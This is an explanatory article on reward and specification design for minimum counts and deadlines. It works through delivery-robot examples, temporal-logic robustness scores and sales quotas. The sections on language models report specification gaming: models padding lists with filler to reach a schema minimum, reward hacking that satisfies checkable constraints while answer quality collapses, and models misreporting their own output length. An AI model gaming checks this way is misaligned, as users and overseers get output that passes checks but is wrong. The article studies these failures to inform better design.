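| Items made | Probability that at least five pass | Total cost | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
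| 6 | 0.89 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.995 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

Making six items is best. A seventh would raise the probability of success by 0.089, slightly less than the penalty for making it. With a penalty of 0.05 per item, the agent should make seven, and with 0.01 it should make eight. With 0.15 it should make none, because even for six items the total penalty would exceed the expected reward.

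An agent that sees each result immediately can stop at the fifth accepted item. It makes 5.6 items on average, always succeeds and has an expected return of 0.44. The spare items allow for rejects, just as a robot leaves a margin before a deadline to allow for slow trips.

### A reward for every item

A reward of 1 for the third delivery gives the agent no feedback on the first two, so a designer may prefer to reward each delivery. The robot then keeps delivering as long as the reward for a delivery exceeds the penalty for making it, even if the ward needs only three meals. Similarly, an agent that receives a reward for every step in a region stays there longer than the specification requires.

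Such a reward can also make the agent miss the minimum more often. The earlier robot chooses between a safe 10-step route and a 4-step shortcut on which it is permanently lost one time in ten. In 30 steps, it can make three deliveries with certainty by always taking the safe route. With a reward of 1 per delivery, its best strategy is to take the shortcut every time, which averages 4.7 deliveries. But its probability of making at least three is then only 0.73, because it may be lost before the third.

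Giving one third of the reward for each of the first three deliveries and nothing after that avoids both problems in this example. The robot still gets feedback on each required delivery, and the safe route is again the best choice.

### The cheapest item that counts

Every item counts equally toward the minimum, so the robot delivers the three parcels that are easiest to deliver. If the ward wanted three hot meals but the label "delivered" also applies to bread rolls, the robot may bring three rolls.

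Inspecting each item doesn't always prevent this. Suppose again that five items must pass, that a careful item carries a penalty of 0.1 and always passes, and that a hasty one carries a penalty of 0.03 and passes with probability 0.6. Making five careful items gives a return of 0.5. Making twelve hasty ones carries a total penalty of 0.36 and succeeds with probability 0.94, for a return of 0.58, so the agent makes twelve hasty items, of which about five fail the inspection. If the inspector accepted only half of the hasty items, making careful ones would be slightly better (0.50 against 0.49).

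Sometimes there are fewer than n genuine items. Padding with something else is then the only way to reach the count.

### Lists with a minimum length

Language models often write lists in a fixed format for other software to read. A schema, a machine-readable description of that format, can set a minimum number of entries. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, tested what models do when a document contains fewer items than the minimum. They collected 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements, each containing zero to six items of a given kind. They then had eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, list the items.

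On documents with too few items, 34.5% of the lists were longer than the true count when the schema set no minimum. A minimum of 3 or 5 raised this to 55.4%, although nothing forced the models to comply. Given an email with a single request and a minimum of 3, Qwen3.5-9B listed the request, a sentence that explained it, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

The models moved toward the minimum but did not always reach it. Six of the eight models, all but the two smallest, lengthened their lists by averages of 0.26 to 1.68 entries. When Barali and Paudel raised the minimum from 3 to 5 for documents with at most two items, the lists grew by only 0.61 entries. A minimum added no entries when the document already held enough items. These averages do not show how many lists ended at exactly the minimum.

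Barali and Paudel count padding as a failure because a schema covers many documents and nobody writes it with a particular one in mind, and because a padded list passes every format check but is still wrong. One could object that the models only did what the schema demanded, but the lists got longer whether or not padding counts as a failure.

Most of the added entries were real text from the document, and about half of them passed a check that each entry occurs in the source. A program that looks for invented entries would therefore miss much of the padding. Several common fixes helped only in part or made things worse:

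- An extra line told the models to list all available items if there were fewer than the minimum. This removed the effect on average, but the models then missed more of the true items.
- Software that forced the models to reach the minimum produced padding in 90.1% of lists. Allowing "N/A" as an entry lowered this to 51.0%.
- The wording "up to k", which sets no minimum at all, still raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 42.7%.
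- Some software sends a list that is too short back to the model with the error message. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised the share of padded lists from 10.0% to 69.0%.

The feedback in the last result resembles training on a pure count, because the model gets complaints about short lists but not about padded ones.

The largest commercial models may behave differently. Barali and Paudel cite a test by Usman (2026), in which GPT-5.5 filled such a list with invented content in only 3 of 20 trials. They also cite Ivgi and colleagues (2024), who asked models to recall 25 facts where at most 10 existed. The models gave correct facts first, then invented ones, then repetitions.

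### Longer lists

Models stop early more often when asked for larger counts. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) asked GPT-4o for eight challenges in a field and got five. This is weak evidence because they tested only three prompts and a few models. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate random draws, limited its lists to 35 values because models consistently skipped values or stopped early when asked for more.

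Models also overshoot. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) had models imitate people who had one minute to name words, and the prompt stated how many correct answers to give. People gave about 17 on average. Of 45 model configurations, 33 came within 10% of the human numbers, and the other 12 produced too many. GPT-4 Turbo missed by 57 words on average. The prompt asked for a specific number, not a minimum, so the extra words were errors rather than a safety margin.

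Nobody seems to have measured how coding agents respond to "write at least ten tests". A test that checks whether 1 equals 1 adds as much to the count as one that finds a bug, so the instruction gives agents an incentive to write trivial tests. Habits from training may still lead them to act differently.

There is a similar gap for agents that learn in simulated environments. The counter experiments by Bester and colleagues and by Yaacov and colleagues did not test whether an agent with a plain minimum count keeps going past it.

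### "At least N words"

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on instructions to write exactly, at most or at least a certain number of words. The tasks included answering questions, summarising and writing stories, in English and Chinese, with word counts from 16 to 8,192. When the instruction was "at least", nearly all models complied up to 512 words, but most fell further short as the minimum rose beyond that. The table shows the average shortfall.

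| Model | At least 512 words | At least 2,048 words | At least 8,192 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 32% | 83% |

These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. The results also don't show whether outputs cluster at N, because Zhang and colleagues count any excess as zero deviation. A model that writes 513 words and one that writes 5,000 both get a perfect score for "at least 512".

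The shortfalls at 8,192 words have several causes. Some models seem unable to write that much. Others stop early or refuse, and such responses made up more than 10% of outputs on average at this length. Zhang and colleagues found refusals even in a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, so later training cannot be the only cause of refusals.

Many models also estimate the length of their own output poorly. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to report their own word counts, the reports were usually closer to the requested number than to the true one. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested length even when its text was longer or shorter. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) finds that models' errors in estimating a text's length grow as the text gets longer. Among the Qwen3 models tested, those that estimated length better also tended to be better at writing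 to a given length.

An agent that accounted for errors in its length estimates would aim above the minimum. If its finished texts vary around the intended length with a standard deviation of 10%, it has to aim for about 1,200 words to reach 1,000 with 95% probability. An agent that treats its estimates as exact has no reason to leave this margin.

Explicitly asking for detail can bring a model's output closer to the requested length. GPT-4o wrote 326 words when Ma and Liu asked for a 1,000-word essay, and 988 when they also told it to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible. They changed the randomness of its output at the same time, so the instruction may not account for the whole increase.

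### Training on instructions that a program can check

A program can check a word count instantly, so developers also use such checks as a training reward. *VerIF* (2025) describes a typical setup, in which code checks constraints such as length and a language model judges those that code cannot check. If code does all the judging, the lowest-effort response that passes earns as much as the best one.

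*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was given only a question, its answer scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers in the response, the model wrote "No." and the numbers from 0 to 4, which met the constraint but scored 2.00 for quality.

They then measured the effect of training on three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were used both with and without written reasoning before the answer, giving five configurations. Each of the 95,373 training prompts combined a request with one to five constraints that code can check, and the reward was the share of constraints met. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated how well each response answered the request.

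| Average over five configurations | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Trained on the checks alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Trained on the checks and a bonus for likely answers | 34.64 | 4.59 |

With the checks alone, responses also became much shorter, falling from 485 to 152 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the smallest model without reasoning. Quality dropped most, by 2.05 points on average, where a response had failed the checks before training and passed afterwards. It also dropped by 1.26 points where the response had passed both times, so meeting harder constraints doesn't fully explain the decline.

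The bonus depends on how probable the model, before training, would find the response if the request had no constraints. Yoon and colleagues first have that model answer each prompt with and without the constraints, and the probabilities of these two answers set a lower and an upper limit. A new response earns the bonus if its probability falls between the limits and it meets at least one constraint. A response below the lower limit earns only the reward for the checks, and one above the upper limit earns nothing.

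The upper limit matters because an agent can also make its responses too probable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probable responses without limits, the smallest model learned to write long, repetitive text averaging 1,677 tokens, and the quality of its responses fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

The constraints in this experiment covered word counts, sentences, formats and more, so the results show how such checks affect quality, but not whether responses cluster at a stated minimum. The models were also small. Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in all three pairs of published OLMo 3 models they compared. In each pair, the version trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints but gave worse answers. That version's training included other tasks, so the checks may not be the only cause.

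*IFDECORATOR* (2025) adds a check on whether the response serves the intent of the instruction, and "trip wires" that detect shortcuts.

### Sales quotas

Salespeople have long worked under minimum counts. Their pay often combines a fixed salary with variable pay that depends on reaching a quota, and *The Effects of Quota Frequency on Sales Force Performance* cites a 1998 estimate that about three-quarters of US firms use quotas in some form. A bonus plan pays a lump sum for reaching the quota, like a yes-or-no reward for meeting the minimum count, while a commission plan pays for each sale beyond the quota, like a reward for every item.

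Economists expect a lump-sum bonus for meeting a quota to discourage effort once the quota is met and to tempt sellers to shift orders between periods. A seller who has already reached the quota can hold an order back for the next period, and one who is just short can persuade a customer to buy early. Manufacturing firms sell more at the end of their fiscal years, and less at the beginning, than in the middle, even after adjusting for seasonal changes in business. This pattern could come from extra effort near the end or from moving orders that would have come anyway. Total sales figures don't distinguish the two, though only extra effort benefits the firm.

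Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied small retail teams whose pay scheme had a lump-sum bonus and several points at which the commission rate rose. Daily sales clustered strongly at the bonus threshold, as the incentive predicts. They also clustered at the points where the rate rose, which standard theory does not predict, because sales beyond such a point pay more than those before it. Kuhn and Yu argue that these points served as goals that were motivating in themselves. People can therefore be drawn to a number even when their pay gives them a reason to go on, much as the language models were drawn to a stated minimum, or even to "up to k".

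Commissions for exceeding a quota seem to help the best salespeople stay productive after they reach it, according to *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, which estimates a model of how a sales force responds to its bonus plan. The paper also finds that quarterly bonuses help weak performers by giving them intermediate targets.

A quota gives no incentive once it is out of reach. Texas McCombs' *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a Swedish electronics retailer with 100 stores and monthly quotas. If the first week was slow, for example because of good weather, salespeople stopped expecting to reach their quota and made minimal effort for the rest of the month. The delivery robot, which has three parcels due by step 12, is in the same position once it has waited three times, because one or two deliveries earn it nothing. The retailer switched to daily quotas,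 so that a bad day affects only that day's target.

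## How can a specification ask for more than the bound?

If a specification sets a deadline or requires at least three parcels, a robot meets it in full by delivering at the last permitted step or stopping after the third parcel. A designer who wants an earlier delivery or a fourth parcel has to express that preference in the formula or the reward. Several techniques do this, and each has side effects.

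### Demanding a margin

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, give a rule for computing temporal robustness, the amount by which a run's timing could shift before the verdict changes. The version that covers delays works like this:

1. At each step where a label is true, count how many steps in a row just before it were also true. Where the label is false, count the false steps in the same way and make the number negative.
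2. For "and", take the lower of the two scores. For "eventually", take the highest score in the window.

Suppose the deadline is step 10 and the robot delivers at step 4. If "delivered" stays true afterwards, because the parcel lies on the desk, the score at step 10 is 6, meaning the delivery could have come six steps later and still met the deadline. If "delivered" is true only during the handover, as in the corridor, no step scores above 0, so the same delivery appears to have no margin. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, since Rodionova and colleagues prove only that a positive score means success and a negative one means failure.

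The alternative is to slide the whole run later and see when the formula fails. The brief handover at step 4 then also scores 6. A second version of each measure covers events that come early. Neither version covers a run in which one event comes early and another late, but *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) does.

If the parcel stays on the desk once delivered, demanding a margin of δ steps is the same as setting the deadline δ steps earlier. With a margin of 3, F≤10 delivered becomes F≤7 delivered. An agent that gains by waiting will still wait until the last permitted step, which is now step 7. But the designer gains three spare steps for anything that training left out, such as a blocked corridor.

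A margin can also make an agent less reliable. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a safe 10-step route and a risky 4-step shortcut, with a deadline of 10. If the designer requires a margin of 2 steps, only the shortcut is fast enough, and the probability of arriving by step 10 falls from 1 to 0.9.

Tightening a limit on a measured quantity raises a similar problem. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, describe a cart that earned 1 for every step on which it kept a pole within 12 degrees of upright and stayed within 2 units of the centre. Each run ended after a fixed number of steps, so the cart could drift slowly towards the edge and still collect the full reward. Stricter limits alone would have left too few rewarded states and slowed learning. They therefore combined limits of 2 degrees and 0.5 units with a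 requirement that the cart's speed keep returning to nearly zero, and scored stretches of 15 steps. The new agent learned much earlier in training to balance the pole for longer. The paper reports the length and reward of the cart's runs, but not how far it drifted.

### Training a robot for a margin

*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports the main test of margins in reinforcement learning. The researchers used Q-learning to train a simulated warehouse robot, with its last few positions as the state. They trained it for 10,000 runs on each task, then tested it on 1,000 more.

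In the first task, the robot had to reach a storage area and stay there for at least two steps, all within 14 steps. The training reward required a margin of 2. In the second, it had to visit two loading stations at least once in every three steps, with a margin of 1.

| Result | Reach and stay | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that met the specification | 96.7% | 64.8% |
| Runs that also had the margin | 96.3% | 55.0% |
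| Average temporal robustness | 8.78 | −3.76 |

In the first task, the robot took the shortest path and stayed until the run ended, although two steps would have been enough. On patrol, it left each station as soon as it had loaded or unloaded.

The reward explains both behaviours. In the first task, a step counts as good if the robot has been in the storage area for the last four steps, two for the specification and two for the margin. The robot receives a reward of e^50 for each good step and 1 for every other step. The formula requires only one good step, but each additional one adds another e^50, so the robot maximises its reward by arriving early and never leaving. On patrol, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each bad step and almost none for a good step. Lingering at one station delays the visit to the other and so risks the larger penalty.

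The exponentials let a sum approximate a maximum, much as in the flag method of Venkataraman and colleagues. In the first task, the sum should indicate whether the run contains any good step. But each step is either good or bad, so the total depends only on the number of good steps. An agent that maximises the expected total prefers a 50% chance of three good steps to the certainty of one, although this halves its probability of success. Wang and colleagues claim that their reward leads to the policy with the highest probability of success if the constant in the exponent is large enough. The bound they use applies to the logarithm of the total, whereas the agent maximises the expected total.

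The patrol result is weaker partly because the task is harder. The formula checks the visits at twelve successive steps, and a run fails if any check fails. Twelve independent checks that each succeed 96.4% of the time would all succeed in about 65% of runs. The reward penalizes each bad step separately, so a run with one bad step loses 1 and a run with six loses 6, though both fail.

Wang and colleagues did not train a robot without a margin for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how much of the early arrival came from the margin. Even with a margin of 0, a reward for every good step would favour arriving early and staying. They calculated how much delay each run could have tolerated, rather than delaying the robot in the tests.

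### Scores that add up good steps

The usual score for "eventually" in signal temporal logic depends only on the best step in the window. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) instead adds up the scores of all the steps that meet the condition. In the paper's example, a signal must lie between 1 and 3 at some time within ten steps. Two signals pass through the middle of this range, so both get the usual score of 1. Their cumulative scores are 2.5 and 7.5, because the second signal reaches the range sooner and stays there longer.

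Other scores treat early arrival and lingering differently. Suppose a robot must be at a charger at some step from 0 to 10, and each step scores 1 if the robot is at the charger and −1 if it isn't. The table compares three runs.

| Score | At the charger only at step 10 | Only at step 2 | From step 2 to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of good steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Smoothed maximum, β = 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
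| Averaged "eventually" | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Temporal robustness, step by step | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The smoothed maximum is the approximation Wang and colleagues used, here with its logarithm. Designers like it because any small change in behaviour changes the score a little, which helps algorithms that improve a policy gradually. It exceeds the true maximum by up to ln(m)/β for m steps, and the excess is largest when many steps score close to the maximum. The excess therefore rewards lingering, even if nobody intended it. It can also give a failed run a positive score. For example, a robot that stays 0.1 short of the charger for all eleven steps scores 0.38.

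*Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) introduced the averaged "eventually". It takes the best value so far at each moment and averages these values over the window, so the robot gains by arriving early but gets nothing extra for staying. The paper gives the example of an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that opens after 1 millisecond scores 0.9, and one that opens after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001.

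Akazaki and Hasuo's logic can also describe what should happen on either side of a bound. A deadline at time 5 with a grace period of 5 gives full credit up to time 5, 0.6 at time 7 and nothing from time 10. For a minimum duration, suppose a gearbox must stay in first gear for 50 milliseconds and preferably longer. If the preference covers the next 10 milliseconds, a gear held for exactly 50 scores 0, one held for 55 scores 0.5 and one held for 60 scores 1. Akazaki and Hasuo used these scores to search for inputs that make a car model break its specification, not to train agents. On some models, the search was several times faster.

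Chen and colleagues instead put the cumulative time into the formula itself, with their operator for "at least τ steps", so the designer states how much time is enough. But this creates a new minimum, and an agent may again do no more than that.

*On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) tests how the choice of score affects learning. A simulated robot with limited speed had to visit two nearby regions, each at least once every four seconds. The paper compares the usual score, a score based on arithmetic and geometric means, and a new one that it introduces. The mean-based score rewards the robot for reaching good states sooner and staying in them longer, which the task doesn't require. The table gives the percentage of 25 training runs that found a workable solution with different amounts of initial guidance.

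| Score | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual (worst or best value) | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic and geometric means | 48 | 28 | 92 |
| New weighted average | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that the averaging score rewarded large improvements in one part of the task too heavily, and that its sudden jumps didn't suit their learning method. Their experiment covers only one task and doesn't separate these possible causes from the reward for lingering.

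The usual score for a task with two parts is the score of the worse part, so an agent gets no credit for improving the better one. Varnai and Dimarogonas instead use an average that gives the worst part the most weight, and agents trained with it met the specification 20 to 25% faster. However, this score can fall when one part improves. If one part is stuck at −1 and the other improves from −0.5 to 1, the combined score falls from −0.93 to almost −1. Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that any score with all six of the properties they want must sometimes fall in this way.

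### Partial credit at every step

The rewards above can be computed only after a stretch of behaviour. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a monitor that gives a reward at every step of a finite run. Each label has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. The monitor is an automaton that also stores numbers, such as the highest value so far for an "eventually" and the lowest so far for an "always". Its reward at each step is the formula's current value times a weight.

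Suppose a label measures how close the parcel is to the desk, with 0 in the mail room, 0.5 in the corridor and 1 at the desk. Over ten steps without slips, the monitors give these totals:

| Run | Yes-or-no monitor | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers at step 2 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Delivers at step 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Stops in the corridor at step 1 | 0 | 5 |

Both monitors reward early delivery, because the reward continues until the run ends. Partial credit also gives the robot some reward for its first successful move, which makes learning easier, but it ranks a robot that stops halfway above one that delivers at step 7. Partial credit also adds nothing once a label reaches 1. A label equal to the number of parcels delivered divided by 3 stops rising at the third delivery, whereas one that divides by 6 keeps rising until the sixth.

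Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors on twelve simulated tasks, using a measure of task completion that the agents could not see. Partial credit beat the yes-or-no monitor on eleven. The gain was largest for a swinging two-part arm, where completion rose from 4.8% to 94.8%, and very small in several grid worlds, where a good distance measure was hard to write. Hand-written rewards still did better on nine of the twelve. The completion figures are averages over all of training, so they combine how quickly an agent learned with how well it performed at the end.

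Once a run breaks a safety formula, Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors give zero or a fixed penalty for the rest of the run and block every other reward. A deadline such as F≤6 delivered, written out with the next-step operator X, meets their definition of a safety formula. A robot that delivers its first parcel one step late would therefore have no reason to deliver the second. They leave a dedicated "within t steps" operator to future work.

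### Ranking the goals

A designer can also rank the goals, so that the agent meets the bound first and uses any remaining freedom for a second goal, which determines whether it does more than the minimum. Haghighi and colleagues pose the problem of satisfying a formula while minimising a cost function that increases with distance travelled, so the vehicle does no more than it must. Rodionova and colleagues require a minimum margin and then seek the largest possible one, which favours finishing early. Their method needs a known system described by linear equations.

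The depot robot, which again must deliver at least every ten steps, shows how much the order matters.

| Order of goals | Steps between deliveries | Average depot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bound, then depot reward | 10 | 0.8 |
| Bound, then shortest gap | 2 | 0 |
| Bound, then depot reward of at least 0.6, then shortest gap | 5 | 0.6 |
| Depot reward, then bound | no upper limit | 1 |

When the depot reward comes first, only robots whose deliveries become ever rarer, or stop, reach the highest average. None of them meets the ten-step bound, so the second goal has no effect. The top two orders give the longest and the shortest possible gap between deliveries. The third gives a gap in between only because the designer chose another number, 0.6.

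Adding the goals together instead of ranking them still leads to extremes. If each delivery earns a bonus b, a robot that delivers every g steps averages 1 + (b − 2)/g, so it chooses a gap of 10 if b is 1.9 and a gap of 2 if b is 2.1. A penalty that grows while people wait works better. If the penalty at each step is 0.16 times the number of steps since the last delivery, the best gap is 5.

Strictly ranking the goals works poorly when success is uncertain. In the slippery corridor with a deadline of 100, even a 90-step wait barely lowers the probability of success. But if maximizing that probability comes first, the robot must leave at once, even if every step in the mail room gives a reward of 1,000. The second goal matters only if the designer accepts a probability slightly below the maximum, for example by setting a threshold such as 0.95.

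### Smaller rewards above the minimum

For counts, the designer can reward items above the minimum, with a smaller reward for each additional one. Suppose a robot earns 1 for completing three deliveries, then 0.4 for the fourth, 0.2 for the fifth, 0.1 for the sixth, and half the previous reward for each one after that. If each delivery also carries a penalty of 0.15 for battery use, the robot maximizes its total reward by stopping after five.

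| Deliveries | Total reward | Total after battery cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.80 |

With the extra rewards, the robot stops at five parcels, because the reward for a sixth wouldn't make up for the effort. Without them, it would stop at three. The designer sets how quickly the reward for each additional parcel falls and doesn't have to choose the final number. Eventual discounting also uses a schedule of falling rewards. Like the minimum, the extra rewards favour the easiest items that count.

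The extra rewards can also make the agent less likely to meet the minimum. The robot with the two routes has 30 steps, enough for exactly three deliveries by the safe route. If we ignore the battery and split the reward of 1 equally between the first three deliveries, three safe trips earn 1 for certain. One safe trip followed by five shortcuts earns 1.39 on average, so the robot chooses this plan and makes at least three deliveries with probability only 0.81.

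Dividing the extra rewards by ten, to 0.04 for the fourth parcel and 0.02 for the fifth, makes the three safe trips the best choice again. But a robot that has time to spare and loses 0.15 on each delivery would then stop at three.
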